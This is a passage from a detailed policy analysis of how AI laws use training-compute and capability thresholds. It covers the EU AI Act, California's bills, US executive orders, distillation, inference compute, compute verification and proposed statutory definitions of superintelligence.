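In early December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that people often overestimate the compute behind the company's models, according to 机器之心's Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 operations, and many took far less. If California counts compute the same way, most of these models are not frontier models under its law.

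Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* suggests that one reason is that the large companies have spent a great deal of compute on experiments to find more efficient training methods. Grok 4 had more pre-training data than any earlier model, yet reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Kumar and Manning assumed that the old division of compute among models would continue, so their forecast for 10^26 will be too high if companies keep getting better results from smaller runs. It could still be right by 2028 if the companies return to very large runs. The forecast for 10^25 is less likely to be too high, because a developer can use far less compute than Grok 4 required and still exceed the EU's threshold.

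These counts also leave out models that nobody outside the company developing them knows about. Anthropic's charts included three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November 2026. A compute threshold can in principle apply to such models, as in Case D, but only if the developer reports them.

### Checking what developers report

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have no independent technical way to confirm how much compute a developer used. Regulators might not even learn of a training run if the developer failed to disclose it.

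Outsiders' estimates are too imprecise to replace the developer's own figure. When Epoch AI tested its benchmark method on Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model that took 7.9×10^24 operations, the estimate was 1.5×10^25, which wrongly put the model above the EU threshold. More recently, a commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong discussion, had guessed that a family of Claude models took 3×10^26 operations, but now thinks some of them took less than 10^26. According to the original post, McCandlish's figure includes training after the main run. He did not publish a number for each model, so outsiders still cannot tell which ones exceeded 10^26.

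Ansari rates the ways of checking compute by how close they are to practical use. Billing records are the most available. Cloud companies already record which chips a customer used, for how long, and how much power they drew. But each company's records cover only its own machines, so a developer could hide a run's total compute by dividing it among several providers. The records are also less independent when a developer trains in its own data centre, as several of the largest do.

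Software can help recognize AI training by its pattern of power use and network traffic. In one set of trials, it identified training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. Nobody has systematically tested it against a developer that disguises its work. Electricity meters can reveal a large computing cluster but cannot show whether it is training AI or running, say, a climate simulation.

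The most direct way to count training compute would be a tamper-resistant counter on the chip. Nvidia's H100 chips already have counters that track operations, but these are meant for finding faults, and someone with access to the chip's control software could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread enough.

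How much this matters depends on who might cheat. Transformer doubts that a company would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it, given a good chance of eventually being exposed. That seems right for a large company under EU or Californian law. A treaty between rival states would need stronger proof, because a government could help conceal a training run. The post by backslashN calls Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for such agreements, since a run that needs fewer chips is easier to hide.

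A more likely problem under domestic law is that developers near the threshold will count operations in the way that favours them. A developer at 1.05×10^25 operations could get below the EU threshold by leaving out an abandoned stage of training or some of the operations used to generate synthetic data, without falsifying any figures. New chips would not solve this, because the dispute would be over which operations belong in the total. The regulator needs access to the training records and a detailed rule on which operations to count.

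With those records, the AI Office could compare the two ways of counting. Suppose a company reported 8×10^24 operations, but its logs showed 20,000 A100 chips training the model for 24 weeks at 40 percent of full speed. The hardware calculation would give about 3.6×10^25. The office would also need to know the precision of the arithmetic, since a chip can usually perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. Even allowing for that, the company would struggle to explain a gap of more than fourfold.

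## Where training compute and risk come apart

Training compute can be a poor guide to how dangerous a model is, even when the developer counts it correctly. Compute thresholds work only if models trained with more compute are usually more capable and if more capable models can do more harm. But developers can make a model more capable in several ways without adding much training compute, and some dangerous models take little compute to train.

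### Newsom's veto and Hooker's critique

California's Senate Bill 1047 would have required the developers of the most expensive models, and the companies that supplied their computing power, to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. It would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 but agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

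Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, warned that a law limited to the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. The bill would therefore apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

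Newsom's objection about settings is the familiar argument for regulating uses, and that argument is weakest for the catastrophic harms the bill targeted. His warning about smaller models is more serious, though he gave no example of such a model.

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker calls the thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She tracked a public leaderboard of open models and found that the best score among models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 percent in two years. Meta's Llama-3, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat the older Falcon, with 180 billion.

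Comparing models by size overstates Hooker's case, because the laws count training operations, not parameters. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2×10^23 operations, as many as a 120-billion-parameter model trained on one trillion. Some small models do well partly because their developers trained them for longer. Hooker also objected that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 operations, and that objection is harder to answer.

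### Better algorithms and better data

Developers keep finding model designs, training methods and ways of selecting data that produce the same ability with fewer operations. For example, removing duplicates from the training text shortens the training run without making the model worse. If the compute needed for a fixed ability falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years it is

C(t) = C(0) / r^t.

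Suppose training a model to have a certain ability takes 10^26 operations today, and r, the factor by which the required compute falls each year, is 3. Two years later it would take 10^26 / 9, or about 1.1×10^25. A model trained with that much compute would be far below the American threshold and only just above the European one.

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models, which found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). The best current estimate is Anson Ho's, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). Ho puts the rate at around tenfold a year once training after the main run is included, with an 80 percent chance that it lies between twofold and fiftyfold.

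| Annual fall in compute needed | What took 10^26 operations takes, two years later | Time for 10^26 to fall to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 2.5×10^25 | 3.3 years |
| 3× | 1.1×10^25 | 2.1 years |
| 10× (best guess) | 10^24 | 1 year |
| 50× | 4×10^22 | 7 months |

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, gives an even higher figure. It gets 60× by giving more weight to some levels of ability than others. The median across levels is 16×.

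The estimates vary so much because few models have both a known training compute and scores that researchers can compare over several years. With so little data, a single pair of models can produce an absurd estimate. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. At that rate, compute efficiency would improve 240-million-fold in a year. Epoch AI treats such cases as outliers, and Ho says his own guess might change from day to day.

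A single rate may also misdescribe the trend. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress from 2017 to 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. One was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which today's language models use. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. In small experiments, a modern transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an LSTM at 10^15 operations, but 26 times less at 3×10^16. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* adds that only about 2.6× of a total gain of 6,930× was independent of scale.

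If that pattern holds, a company at the frontier gains much more from new methods than somebody with a few chips. The compute needed for a dangerous ability could then fall quickly from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, but the decline could slow well before a home computer was enough. The evidence for this is thin. The experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, so the results for 10^23 are an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude, and the experiments did not test the effect of better data.

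Even the slow estimates are a problem for a fixed threshold. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that the government has to lower the threshold once developers can train a catastrophically dangerous model below it. If one consumer graphics chip were ever enough to train such a model, governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible.

Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, suggest studying "effective compute", which multiplies the number of training operations by the gain in efficiency since a base year. The idea is sound but hard to write into law while the rate of efficiency gain is so uncertain. Two years after the base year, a run of 10^25 operations would count as 4×10^25 if efficiency doubled each year, and as 2.5×10^28 if it rose fiftyfold each year.

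A May 2024 draft of California's Senate Bill 1047 offered a way around this problem. As Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) note in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, the draft covered any model trained with enough compute that it could be expected to match a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024 on common benchmarks. The final bill kept the 10^26 threshold but dropped the comparison with 2024 models.

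### Distillation and Case B

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The teacher has extracted useful patterns from a huge amount of messy text, so the student learns much more efficiently from its answers than from the original text. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities and took 3 percent of the compute.

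The amount of compute that distillation saves varies widely. Pistillo and Villalobos cite one student model that took 50 times less compute than its teacher, and a set of experiments in which the best distilled models saved only 60 percent compared with ordinary training. They use a tenfold saving as a working figure.

In Case B, a small model trained on a larger one's outputs nearly matches it. Suppose the teacher is the 400-billion-parameter model that took 3.6×10^25 operations to train, and it writes a trillion tokens of text. The student has 20 billion parameters and trains on this text plus nine trillion other tokens:

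6 × (2×10^10) × 10^13 = 1.2×10^24 operations.

The AI Act also counts the 8×10^23 operations spent on writing the synthetic text, bringing the student's total to 2×10^24, a fifth of the European threshold. Adding the teacher's training would raise the total to 3.8×10^25, well above the threshold, but neither Article 51 nor recital 111 mentions counting it. The Act therefore does not presume that the student poses systemic risk. The law firm Fenwick notes in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* that the strategy may still fail, since the Act allows regulators to classify a model by its capabilities.

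California's Senate Bill 53 counts the computing operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes to an existing model. A student model trained from scratch on a teacher model's text is not obviously a changed version of the teacher, so the teacher's operations probably don't count. Counting them would make no difference in this example, because even the teacher was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

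OpenAI's o4-mini may be a real model of this kind, whether or not OpenAI made it by distillation. Judging by the model's small size, Epoch AI thinks training it probably took fewer than 10^25 operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines scores from 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability, on which o4-mini scored 2.47. The larger o3 scored 2.51, and GPT-4.5, which used many times more compute than o4-mini, scored only 2.09.

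Distillation mostly spreads abilities that a larger model already has, so somebody must first train that larger model, the teacher. A regulator that watches the largest models could therefore learn of a danger before it spreads to smaller, cheaper models. But a company could train a teacher above the compute threshold, keep it secret and sell only the smaller student model, and the regulator would have to find out about the teacher another way.

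Pistillo and Villalobos suggest treating a student model as above the threshold whenever its teacher is, or lowering the threshold tenfold for distilled models. The first rule is better because it doesn't depend on an estimate of how much distillation reduces training compute. But it would need to set a minimum amount of training on the teacher's answers. Otherwise, a shop's customer-service bot would count as a frontier model if its developer had trained it on a few hundred answers from one. A student's developer may also not know how much compute another company used to train the teacher.

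### Enlarging and fine-tuning existing models

A developer can also enlarge a model it has already trained. It copies the old parameters into a bigger model, adds new ones and continues training, so the bigger model starts with much of what the old one had learned. In published experiments, this reduced training compute by 20 to 76 percent. If a model would take 1.5×10^25 operations to train from scratch and enlargement halves that, the total is 7.5×10^24. The AI Act probably counts the training of both models, because its threshold is cumulative, but the total is still below the threshold of 10^25.

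Fine-tuning usually takes little compute and seldom changes a model's general abilities much. But if a threshold ignores fine-tuning, a developer could avoid it by calling a large amount of further training "fine-tuning". To distinguish the two, Pistillo and Villalobos used a published scaling law to calculate that 14.4 percent more training compute lowers a model's loss (its average error in predicting text) by 2 percent. That is about the smallest improvement that researchers could distinguish from chance. They would therefore count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 percent of the original compute.

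President Biden's Executive Order 14110 did not make clear whether fine-tuning compute counted toward its threshold. Under Senate Bill 1047, it apparently would have counted only if the starting model was above 10^26 operations, so a developer could have trained a model with 9×10^25 operations, fine-tuned it with another 3×10^25, and avoided coverage despite a total of 1.2×10^26. The AI Act and Senate Bill 53 close this gap by counting training and fine-tuning compute together.

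No percentage fully solves the problem, because average error is a poor measure of particular abilities. Pistillo and Villalobos mention a method that greatly improved performance on practical tasks with only 0.1 to 1 percent of the original compute. Fine-tuning can also make a model safer. Hooker points out that two models with the same training compute count as equally risky even if only one had safety training. This flaw is less serious than it seems, because someone who obtains the weights may be able to remove the safety training cheaply.

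### More computing at the time of use: Case C

A model uses computation, known as inference compute, to produce each answer, and a developer can improve the answers by using more of it. The model can reason at length before it replies, or write a hundred answers and select the best. It can also search for documents, use tools or read whole books that the user supplies. Hooker gives the example of a user who puts sensitive biological data into the prompt, which could make the number of training operations irrelevant.

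Extra compute at inference can replace some training compute. On one mathematics benchmark, generating ten times as many candidate answers helped a model as much as five times the training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute can replace about a 100-fold increase in training compute. The benefit then levels off for most tasks, but it continues for mathematics and coding, where up to a million times more inference compute can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

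Case C is a model that gains much of its ability in this way after training. Suppose training took 6×10^24 operations. If the later improvements were worth 5 to 20 times the original compute, an estimate Hooker also cites, the model would perform like one trained with 3×10^25 to 1.2×10^26 operations. At the upper end, it would match models above the American threshold, even though its official training compute would still be below the European one.

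Recital 111 of the AI Act counts only operations carried out before deployment, and its examples are all ways of making the model. If the developer uses reinforcement learning before release to teach the model to reason for longer, those operations count, but the ones the model later uses to reason for users don't. Caputo (2025) concludes in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that the compute threshold may miss the real source of a reasoning model's ability unless regulators interpret "cumulative" quite broadly.

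| Compute used for | Executive Order 14110 | AI Act | Senate Bill 1047 (vetoed) | Senate Bill 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Unclear | Counts | Apparently counts only if the starting model was above 10^26 | Counts |
| Writing synthetic training text | Not mentioned | Counts | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Training the teacher (Case B) | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
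| Answering users (Case C) | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count | Does not count |

Pistillo and Villalobos would convert extra inference compute into its equivalent in training compute and add it to the total. In their example, a typical model trained with 10^24 operations uses about 10^11 operations per token generated. If a developer raised that to 10^14, the model would count as having taken 10^26 operations to train.

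A model has no single level of inference compute, because customers often choose how much it uses. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's model scored 43 on a general index at its lowest setting and 57 at its highest, with the same training and weights. A law could count the compute used at the highest setting on sale, but a customer could use more by asking the same question a thousand times.

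Cost limits the problem to some extent. A company that serves millions of people cannot afford to use a thousand times the usual computation for every reply. But someone who wants one dangerous answer might pay for that much, and so might a developer that uses the model for its own research.

### Narrow models, such as those for biology

The general models discussed so far are more capable than their training compute suggests. Newsom's "smaller, specialized models" raise a different problem, because a model that handles only proteins or molecules needs far less compute than one that also writes essays and software. In 2025, Epoch AI searched for biology models trained with more than 10^25 operations and found none. The drug-discovery model that generated 40,000 possible chemical weapons was also specialized.

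Executive Order 14110 addressed this with a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. By 2024, a protein model called xTrimoPGLM had used six times that much training compute. Hooker found no sign that it or similar models were decidedly riskier than earlier ones, and suggested the threshold may have been too low.

The special rule covered only models trained "mainly" on biological data, so a developer could keep that data below half of the total and face only the general threshold, which was a thousand times higher. Hooker gives the example of Galactica, a model trained on scientific text that could work with biological sequences but probably fell outside the special rule.

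Lowering the compute threshold for general-purpose models would not help the EU regulate models that only design proteins. Under the Commission's guidelines, these models are unlikely to count as general-purpose because they cannot write text or turn text into images or video. A regulator has to look at their training data and what they can produce.

### Whether the most capable models still use the most compute

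Defenders of compute thresholds can accept much of this and still argue that new dangers will appear first in the largest models. Transformer argued in 2024 that frontier language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. The models of 2025 no longer reliably fit that pattern. The table combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, many of them rough, with capability scores from Ho and colleagues.

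| Model | Estimated training compute | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1×10^25 | 1.60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 3.6×10^25 | 1.81 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 3.4×10^25 | 2.22 |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 6.4×10^25, perhaps above 10^26 | 2.09 |
| o4-mini (April 2025) | probably below 10^25 | 2.47 |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 1.5×10^26 (speculative) | 2.26 |
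| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 5×10^26 | 2.51 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | about 10^26 | 2.65 |

GPT-5 was the most capable model in the table but used about a fifth as much training compute as Grok 4, and less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that new methods for training models to reason let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. OpenAI could apply these methods quickly to a smaller model, but applying them to one as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time, data and experiments than it could spare.

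Epoch AI expected this to be temporary. It forecast that companies would return to larger training runs once they had learned to use the new methods at scale, and that GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's capabilities index with 166 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164, according to the organization's *AI software progress*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to years of research and large investments in pre-training and reinforcement learning. That fits the forecast, but OpenAI has not published the model's size, so outsiders cannot confirm the prediction.

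The forum post *Over eight months of progress in two* guesses from Anthropic's total chip supply that training Claude Mythos took about 10^27 operations. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish puts most of the company's 2026 models below 10^26. Both could be right, because Mythos could be one of the exceptions.

Caputo predicted in January 2025 that companies would rely less on ever-larger pre-training runs, partly because they were running short of good text. He was right that models could become more capable without larger pre-training runs. But Grok 4 and OpenAI's continued spending suggest that large runs have not ended. Companies now combine them with other methods, and outsiders cannot see in what proportions.

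A compute threshold works if the most dangerous models are above it, even if the best model did not use the most compute. By that standard, the European threshold of 10^25 worked fairly well in 2025, since o4-mini is the only model in the table that probably fell below it. The American threshold did worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was below it, GPT-5 was roughly on it, and according to McCandlish, several frontier models of 2026 were also below it.

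Even a well-placed threshold gives only a short warning. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* estimates that frontier abilities are likely to be widely available within a year in open models that run on a personal computer. If a large model proved able to help a novice make a pathogen, the regulator would have months to prepare before people could download a smaller model with the same ability, and that model might be below every threshold.

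## Capability as a trigger: tests, designation and legal definitions of AGI

If the danger lies in what a model can do, a law can base its duties on tests of the model's abilities instead of on the number of training operations. The small model in Case B, trained on a larger one's outputs, would then face the same duties as any other model that performs as well, even though its training took only a fifth of the EU's compute threshold. The AI Act allows this approach, and a US executive order of June 2026 uses it for models that could help carry out cyberattacks. Some members of Congress want to go further and define superintelligence in law. But training logs don't show a model's abilities, so somebody has to choose a test, run it competently and decide which result triggers the duties.

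### Three kinds of threshold

A general benchmark is a standard set of tasks, such as exam questions or programming problems, on which developers compare their models. A law could set a minimum score on one. It could instead name a specific dangerous ability, or set an accepted level of risk, meaning the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. In a statute, they might look like this:

| Threshold | Possible wording | What officials must find out |
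|---|---|---|
| Score on a general benchmark | "This chapter applies to a model that scores at least 70 percent on the tests in Schedule 1." | The test results |
| Specific dangerous ability | "This chapter applies to a model that, without its safeguards, enables a person untrained in biology to complete the tasks in Schedule 2." | What novices can do with the model and without it |
| Accepted level of risk | "No developer may release a model that adds more than one expected death a year." | The model's abilities, its safeguards, who will use it and what they will attempt |

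American officials have used the first two. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* quotes intelligence guidance that describes frontier models as general-purpose systems that perform near the best on "widely accepted publicly available benchmarks" or similar assessments. The June executive order covers only hacking ability.

A general benchmark and a test for a dangerous ability can give opposite results. A program that only designs proteins would fail a general benchmark because it cannot read the questions, yet it might be very good at designing toxins. Conversely, Vanschoren (2025) writes in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* that a model can have advanced abilities without posing a high risk.

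A risk threshold takes in more than ability. Suppose people make N attempts a year to use a model for an attack, a share b of them get past its safeguards, a share s of those succeed because of the model's help, and each attack kills D people. Then

expected deaths per year = N × b × s × D.

With 100 attempts a year, b and s both at 1 percent, and 1,000 deaths per attack, we would expect 10 deaths a year. If the developer publishes the weights and attackers can remove the safeguards, b rises to 100 percent and expected deaths rise to 1,000 a year, a hundredfold increase in risk with no change in the model's capability.

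This is closest to how the AI Act defines risk, and in principle it is the right measure. However, nobody knows the values of N, b and s, so two honest analysts could easily disagree by a factor of a thousand. The legislature would also have to say how many expected deaths it accepts. California's legislature avoided this by putting numbers on the harm but describing the probability only as "foreseeable and material".

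A risk threshold also works badly as a trigger, because a developer would have to complete a full risk assessment to find out whether the law required one. It is better suited to a later decision, such as whether a model's safeguards are good enough.

Senator Marsha Blackburn has circulated a discussion draft that would combine these approaches. According to Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* (2026), federal regulators would evaluate advanced systems that they consider to exceed thresholds of capability, scale or risk. Regulators would therefore largely decide which systems to evaluate.

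### Article 51 and the power to designate

Under Article 51(1) of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", evaluated with suitable tools such as benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. These criteria are easy to overlook because the 10^25 figure is so prominent.

A provider can therefore owe the extra duties without reaching 10^25 operations and without any decision by the Commission. *Article 52*, in the European Commission's edition, requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the capability condition, or of learning that it will. The wording covers a student model that matches the best models on the market, but the provider would have trouble knowing when the two weeks began, because Article 51 names no benchmark or score. The Commission has the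 power to add them.

The capability condition is also relative. It compares a model with the most advanced ones, so the standard rises whenever someone releases a better model. This is odd for weapons risks, because a model that can guide a novice to a pathogen does not become harmless when a more capable one is released. Recital 111, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, says that benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of systemic risk as well as of capability, which gives the Commission some basis for choosing a fixed standard instead.

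For designation, the Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it. Either way, it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces in full:

- the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute or a substitute such as cost, time or energy
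- the kinds of input and output, for example text, images or biological sequences
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how well the model adapts to new tasks, how autonomous it is and which tools it can use
- the model's reach, measured by registered business users and registered end-users

These criteria cover much of what a compute threshold misses. The Commission could designate the student model in Case B because of its benchmark results, and the model in Case C because of the tools its developer added after training. In its answers to companies, the Commission writes that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive". A model that only designs proteins could probably still not be designated, despite the reference to biological sequences, because the Commission can designate only general-purpose models.

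The Annex presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Meeting this threshold settles only one criterion and does not by itself justify designation, since Recital 111, in the European Commission's edition, calls for an overall assessment of the criteria. The count can also understate a model's reach. A model that a single company builds into an app with ten million users has one business user. The Annex also lists end-users but sets no threshold for them.

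Reach matters for a different kind of harm. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. Röttger and colleagues are mainly concerned about bias. For example, an assistant that tends to argue against AI regulation might sway a small fraction of its users, which hardly matters if it has a thousand users but could affect public opinion if it has a hundred million. The model need not be especially capable. They think that reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe, but that harms of this kind are almost certainly occurring already. They propose that providers above a certain size report their monthly users to the regulator.

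The legal basis for designating a model on reach alone is less secure than they suggest. They point to recital 111, which treats high-impact capabilities and a significant market impact due to reach as alternatives. But the Act's definition of systemic risk covers only risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. A provider with a popular but mediocre model could argue that its model poses no such risk. Since a recital cannot override an article, the provider would have a fair chance of winning in court.

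Once the Commission has designated a model, the provider must wait six months before requesting a reassessment, and must give objective, detailed and new reasons. The Commission must also publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. It has told providers how to submit their notifications, but does not appear to have announced any designation or published the list. It therefore seems not to have used its power to designate models on grounds other than the compute threshold, and no court has had a chance to rule on how much evidence a designation needs.

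### Turning "high-impact capabilities" into a score

The Commission has asked outside experts to work on the missing tests. In October 2025, its science service, the Joint Research Centre (2025), published six studies by these experts on how to classify general-purpose models. The studies do not represent the Commission's position.

The most concrete is by Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*. The regulator would keep a table of models and their scores on several benchmarks. A statistical method called principal component analysis would then find the weighted combination of scores that best captures how the models differ, which Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret as general ability. With four benchmarks and more than 30 models, they obtained

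Score = 2.60 × M + 3.27 × G + 2.30 × A + 1.98 × H − 5.25.

Here M is the share of correct answers on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, and G is the share on GPQA-diamond, a set of science questions that can each take an expert more than half an hour. A stands for the hardest level of the MATH mathematics benchmark, and H stands for HumanEval, a set of programming tasks.

The threshold is the score of a reference model. Hobbhahn and colleagues use OpenAI's GPT-4o as an example, which scores 0.99. A model with 75, 55, 60 and 90 percent on the four benchmarks would score 1.66 and count as having high-impact capabilities. A model with 66, 42, 50 and 85 percent would score 0.67 and would not.

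Developers would not have to run every test. Under the illustrative cut-offs, a model needs no further testing if it scores below 65 percent on MMLU-Pro or does poorly on the science and mathematics questions. Only the remaining models would take the more expensive tests, in which they work as agents on software and machine-learning problems. Transformer objects that a capability trigger would make thousands of start-ups pay for elaborate evaluations. Testing in stages largely answers this objection, at least for general benchmarks, which most developers run anyway, but tests for dangerous abilities cost far more.

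The formula cannot determine where the threshold should be. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave the choice of reference model to the regulator, as a matter of law, policy and risk, and leave open whether their method is legally suitable for classifying models under Article 51. If the regulator chose GPT-4o, released in 2024, the category would now cover a great many models, including small ones. Moving the reference up every six months, as Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend, would remove older models from the category even if they were no safer than before.

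In a separate study, Vanschoren proposes adding safety benchmarks, which test for harmful outputs and behaviour, for the four risks that the Code of Practice singles out, to make the result better reflect actual danger. Vanschoren considers the cybersecurity tests quite mature but those for manipulation still early. One survey found 144 safety evaluations, but many are narrow, and many contain test questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable.

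To save money, Vanschoren would require the most demanding safety tests only for models that exceed a capability threshold or that the provider intends for high-risk fields. This is hard to reconcile with the warning that a model behind the frontier can still be dangerous. Such a model would be exempt unless its provider declared a high-risk purpose, and a provider could avoid the tests by not declaring one.

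*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), in the same collection, proposes an alternative to the Commission's threshold of 10^23 operations for deciding whether a model is general-purpose. *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models*, a conference paper on the same approach, explains that evaluators would measure a model in four domains, including comprehension and logical reasoning, and combine the results into one measure of generality. Another study in the collection proposes considering how much a model's behaviour has changed when deciding whether a modified version is a new model. In Case E, this could detect the company's removal of an open model's refusals, which the one-third rule misses because it took very little compute.

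### A secret benchmark for hacking

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified method for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which specializes in electronic espionage and code-breaking, makes the determination after consulting other officials. Developers take part voluntarily, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing requirement.

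The order mentions neither training compute nor general intelligence. A modest model could qualify if it were unusually good at finding security flaws, but excellence at mathematics would not qualify a model that was poor at hacking. This category is narrower than the EU's but much more clearly connected to harm. The order would not help with biological weapons, manipulation or a loss of control that involved no hacking.

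The law firm Ropes & Gray objects that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet a secret standard, and that the public cannot comment on the standard as it normally could on a federal one. Foreign developers may also hesitate to give a model to an American intelligence agency.

Keeping the test secret prevents developers from training a model on the questions, and it avoids giving attackers a list of the hacking tasks that worry the NSA. The order also lets developers ask the government whether a model qualifies while they are still working on it. This seems adequate for a voluntary scheme, but it would be much harder to fine a company for crossing a threshold it was not allowed to see. A mandatory law could instead publish the ability it covers, such as breaking into a well-defended company network without human help, and keep only the test tasks secret.

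### Defining superintelligence in a statute

A legislature could also try to define the most advanced AI directly. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal do so in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Under their bill, artificial superintelligence is AI that has, or that someone can easily modify to have, all of these characteristics:

- It can work effectively on its own for long stretches, pursuing broad goals in open-ended settings.
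- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across most domains or tasks".
- It can potentially show a capacity to modify or enhance its own functions in ways that could plausibly get around human control, posing substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity.

Each part is hard to apply, even though it sounds reasonable. The bill does not define a long stretch, so it is unclear whether an AI agent that works on software for a day qualifies. It also does not specify whether the system must match an average adult or an expert.

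Whether a model exceeds humans in "most domains" depends on how officials divide up human knowledge. A model might beat people at every branch of mathematics and at nothing else. If the official list has 20 domains and mathematics is one of them, the model exceeds humans in one of 20. If the list instead splits mathematics into 20 branches and keeps the other 19 domains, the model exceeds humans in 20 of 39, a majority.

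By contrast, the last characteristic is too easy to meet. An AI need only "potentially" have a capacity that "could plausibly" circumvent control. A prosecutor could argue that this describes many agents that write code, including code for training AI, and a defence lawyer could answer that no existing system poses an unprecedented risk to humanity. Neither could cite a measurement that would settle the dispute.

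In this bill the vagueness does little harm, because no company's duties depend on the definition. The duty to take part in a federal testing programme, and the penalty of at least $1 million a day, apply to developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The definition of superintelligence only determines what the Department of Energy must study and report to Congress, including options as drastic as nationalization. The drafters seem right to have used a numerical threshold for developers' duties and a descriptive definition only for the study. In February 2026, AGORA still listed the U.S. Senate bill as proposed.

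*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in September 2026, would attach far heavier consequences to a definition. It would permanently ban superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. A system would count as superintelligence if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. As in the Senate bill, a system would also count if someone could easily modify it to reach human-level performance.

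| | Hawley and Blumenthal | Sanders and Casar |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with people | Matches or exceeds them in most domains or tasks | Matches or exceeds them in a broad range of domains or tasks |
| Other characteristics | Long autonomous operation and potential self-modification beyond human control, both required | Ability to disempower humanity, sufficient by itself |
| What depends on the definition | Studies and policy options | A ban with criminal penalties |

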